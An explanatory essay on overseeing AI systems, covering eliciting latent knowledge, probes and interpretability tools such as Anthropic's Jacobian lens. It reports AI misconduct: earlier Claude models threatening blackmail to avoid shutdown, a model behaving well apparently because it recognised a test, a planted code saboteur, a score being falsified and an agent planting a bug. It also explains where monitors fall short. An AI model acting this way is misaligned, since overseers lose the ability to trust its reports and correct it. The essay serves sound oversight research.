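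The conclusion is about what the observer should expect, so it doesn't rule out bad luck. An agent might act on an assumption that the overseer has good reason to think silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano considers the conclusion good enough because people worry about AI when they expect something bad to happen, and the argument would remove that expectation.

The second assumption is more troublesome, because it excludes situations that differ from training. Suppose an agent has learned to behave well until somebody publishes the factors of a particular very large number. It earns full reward throughout training, and it may have no belief about how it will behave afterward that the overseer could discover. The overseer would need to understand how the agent works well enough to predict its behavior, which requires more than learning what the agent knows.

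Most of the difficulty is in the third assumption. The argument shows that universality would solve the problem for actions the overseer rewards, but it doesn't provide a universal overseer. Christiano proposed several candidates based on debate and on teams of people who divide up questions, and thought the practical versions would all need further ideas.

### Hubinger's lookup table

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a system can carry out a harmful plan without containing anything that looks like a belief. Suppose an agent searches for ways to deceive its overseer. A universal overseer would know about the search. A table listing what the agent would have done in every possible situation would produce the same deceptive actions without searching for anything. Someone who ascribed beliefs to the table only by examining its inner workings would find stored entries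 and might conclude that the overseer had nothing left to learn.

Nobody expects to build AI from a table of that size, but training can have a similar effect. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. The imitating model may learn to produce the other's deceptive outputs without learning the reasoning behind them. Ordinary training also does much of its searching before anyone uses the system. It makes many small adjustments and keeps those that raise the reward, so a network can end up with a behavior that earns reward because it fools people, without representing that fact anywhere.

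The remedy is to ascribe beliefs to the whole process that produced the system, including its training. Christiano's post suggests something similar for cases where someone selects one computation from many candidates. Hubinger agreed that it may be easy to include the training process in the definition, but he worried that the definition would be hard to apply. Even researchers who understood every part of a finished network might also need to understand why training put each part there.

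### Reasons without short arguments

Christiano expected systems that "just work" to be the hardest to oversee. He considered programs that a computer finds by searching for anything that predicts a set of past answers, and asked what an overseer would have to do to match them.

Suppose the search finds a poker program that reasons from rules, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with the same data can follow the steps, see that the rule explains Bob's past games, and come to believe it, thereby gaining all the knowledge the program uses.

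A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about them, but it contains only positions and forces. The overseer has to search for a bridging hypothesis that relates arrangements of atoms to facts about people and makes sense of both.

Christiano's last example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The numbers must satisfy many constraints and maximize a certain mathematical quantity, and the forecast is the number in one corner. If the forecasts are good, the rest of the table probably also contains true information about the world, but its rows are unlabeled. Mathematicians could explain why the method tends to work, but their argument might be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the program.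 Christiano doubts that every good way of reasoning has such an argument. He hopes that an overseer could learn to interpret and trust the table from its success, but calls his discussion of this speculative.

An overseer can reasonably rely on a method because it has worked, as long as the overseer uses only the kind of output that has been tested, which in this example is the corner number. The rest of the table may contain information that is relevant to whether a particular forecast is safe to act on, and a record of good forecasts doesn't reveal it. Similarly, a bank that has checked a year of blocked payments may know that the model catches fraud well but know nothing about the surnames.

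Developers could avoid the problem by using only kinds of model that people understand. Christiano has suggested that a linear regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. If a fraud score adds 20 points for a purchase abroad and 1 point for every $100 spent, those two numbers are all the model has learned. But even a simple kind of model can be hard to understand if it has many inputs. With 40,000 inputs, people could still read each number but could miss a bias against foreign surnames that was spread over hundreds of inputs correlated with those names. Simple models may also catch less fraud, which is the same drawback as with Dai's rule of rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand.

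### Eliciting latent knowledge

Some unreported facts are easy to understand once somebody states them, such as the fact that the two accounts have the same owner. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) concentrates on such facts. In a talk on the same problem, Christiano gave the example of a video model, which may infer the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. Researchers call this information latent knowledge because the model holds and uses it but doesn't report it. The problem is to train the model to report it truthfully.

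The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks, sensors and machines, often in sequences too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they will like. It can get a good video by stopping a thief, or by letting the thief leave with the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera.

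To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent the picture. The developers add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weaker AI operates the vault and makes obvious moves.

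Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's internal values and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
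|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| The thief puts up a picture with its edges visible | An obvious picture | No | No | No |
| The thief puts up a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes | None |

The reporters give the same answers in the first three rows, so they receive the same training reward. They differ only in the last row, the case developers built the reporter for. The developers can't simply add that row to the training data, because the people writing the labels would see the diamond and answer "yes".

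Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 training answers, people thought the diamond was there when it was gone. The direct translator's answers would differ from the labels in those 50 cases, while the human simulator could match every label by reproducing the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues set most such errors aside to show that the problem remains even with perfect labels.

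The developers could add more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is worthwhile but are unwilling to rely on it, because a more capable system might find a way to fool every camera. They also dislike the idea of needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator, and notes that the direct translator might be easier to learn because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. The paper looks for training strategies that work even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a strategy. A strategy rejected this way might still work on real networks. But developers who see a reporter answer every test question correctly can't tell from its answers which kind they have.

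### Reading internal states with probes

Researchers can try to read a fact from the network without training it to report anything. The standard tool is a probe, the small classifier that Li and colleagues used on models that analyzed computer code. In its simplest form, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of internal values at some point in the network, w contains one weight for each value, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that, say, the diamond is gone. Researchers choose w and b so that p matches the labels on a set of examples.

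A probe trained this way has the same weakness as the reporter. The network may represent both "the diamond is gone" and "a person would think the diamond is gone", and the two fit the labels equally well if people judged every training example correctly.

To avoid depending on human labels, some researchers looked for truth using only its logical structure. They presented each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimized

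(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero if the probe gives one of the versions a probability of zero. A probe that detects the truth scores zero on both, but in 2023 Farquhar and colleagues objected that many other probes do too. For example, a probe that accepts "yes" for every question that mentions a bank and "no" for every other question also scores zero, even though it ignores which answers are correct. In their experiments, the method sometimes picked up an irrelevant word that they had added to the questions. It could also pick up a fixed opinion or a prediction of what somebody else would say, since these are consistent too.

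Even a probe that detects the right thing may find information that the network doesn't use. The bank's model might store each customer's surname because the surname was in the text, and a probe could read it from the internal values even if it never affected a decision. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal values, as Li and colleagues did.

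### Reading words the model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find the internal states that a model could put into words. They worked at Anthropic, mainly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change in the internal values h at one layer of the network on the values h_final at the last layer:

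J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They took the average over positions in 1,000 texts, and counted effects on later words as well as the next one. The matrix J therefore describes what an internal state tends to make the model write across many contexts. To read a particular state, the researchers compute

word scores = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

where W is the matrix that the network normally uses to turn its final values into scores for words, norm rescales the values, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

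For example, the researchers gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the internal values for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

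Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to examine ordinary probes. They built a probe for each unspoken concept, such as China in a question that refers to the country only indirectly, and split it into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically made up 10–15% of the probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the readable part fixed. So a probe may detect a concept largely through internal values that have little effect on the answer.

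Another experiment showed that a model can use the same fact in one task and ignore its readable form in another. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in the language | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
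| Continue the passage | None, continues in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | None, still detects an inserted French sentence |

The reading for the third task included "Spanish", but the model kept writing in Spanish after the researchers removed it, so the model must have used the information in some other form. An overseer who saw the reading might mistakenly think that "Spanish" explained why the model wrote in that language.

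Conversely, a model can use information that the lens does not show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line at about the right place, which requires something like a count of the characters, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. The information was already in the network, but it took a readable form only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

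### What the readings have caught

Some lens readings reveal a reason for the model's behavior that an overseer would want to know. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this test, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related words in the internal values, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

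Someone who judged only the model's replies would have approved of them. But the model may have behaved well partly because it recognized a test. If so, its replies are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company. Informed oversight should prevent mistakes like approving an output without knowing this.

The lens also gave warning signs in a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary requests, where the model's answers looked unremarkable, the lens reading contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The researchers already knew about the sabotage, so this shows that the lens can detect a planted goal, but not how often it would detect one that nobody suspected.

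### Are the readings faithful?

A reading of a network's internal values is an explanation too, and it can be plausible but unfaithful. The swaps test whether the named concept affected the answer, so they are good evidence for particular readings, and stronger evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a tutorial by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, which makes it less likely that the readings are specific to Claude.

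The readings are far from complete, though. The part of the internal values that the lens can read never accounts for more than 10% of their variation, and it usually contains a few dozen words at most. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Each reading is also a list of single words that doesn't show how they relate to each other. If "manipulation" appears while a model edits a file of test results, it could be the model's plan, its assessment of what it is doing, or a concept prompted by the suspicious text. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, and Anthropic's researchers made the natural inference that the word was a sign of intent, but the reading alone did not establish this.

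Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is enough for monitoring. They suspect that training could reinforce a harmful behavior until it becomes automatic and no longer appears in the readings, just as the model's fluent Spanish does not appear. The bank model's bias against foreign surnames could easily be automatic from the start. The lens would be even less likely to reveal the pattern with no short description, because it can only show concepts that have a word.

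Other methods produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together, one to turn a network's internal values into text and the other to reconstruct the values from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so no person has to find the text convincing. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these texts did better than agents given other tools.

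This reward tracks faithfulness much more closely than human approval does, because leaving out important information should make the reconstruction worse. But it rewards texts that the second model can use, and these may not be true. Suppose the first model writes "the customer is a careful saver" whenever the bank's model has detected a foreign surname. If the second model learns what this phrase stands for, the reconstruction will be accurate but a human reader will be misled. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that describe internal states in free text have an added risk of confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the internal values. Researchers can test individual sentences by changing the internal values, but they have to know which ones to change.

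Training can also change the readings. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles. They never trained it on the tasks themselves. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to report on the work so far. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the readings. When the researchers suppressed these words in the model's internal values, the score rose to 0.22, so in this case they were contributing to the model's honesty. If a developer instead rewarded a model directly for reassuring readings, the model could earn the reward by changing the words and keeping the behavior.
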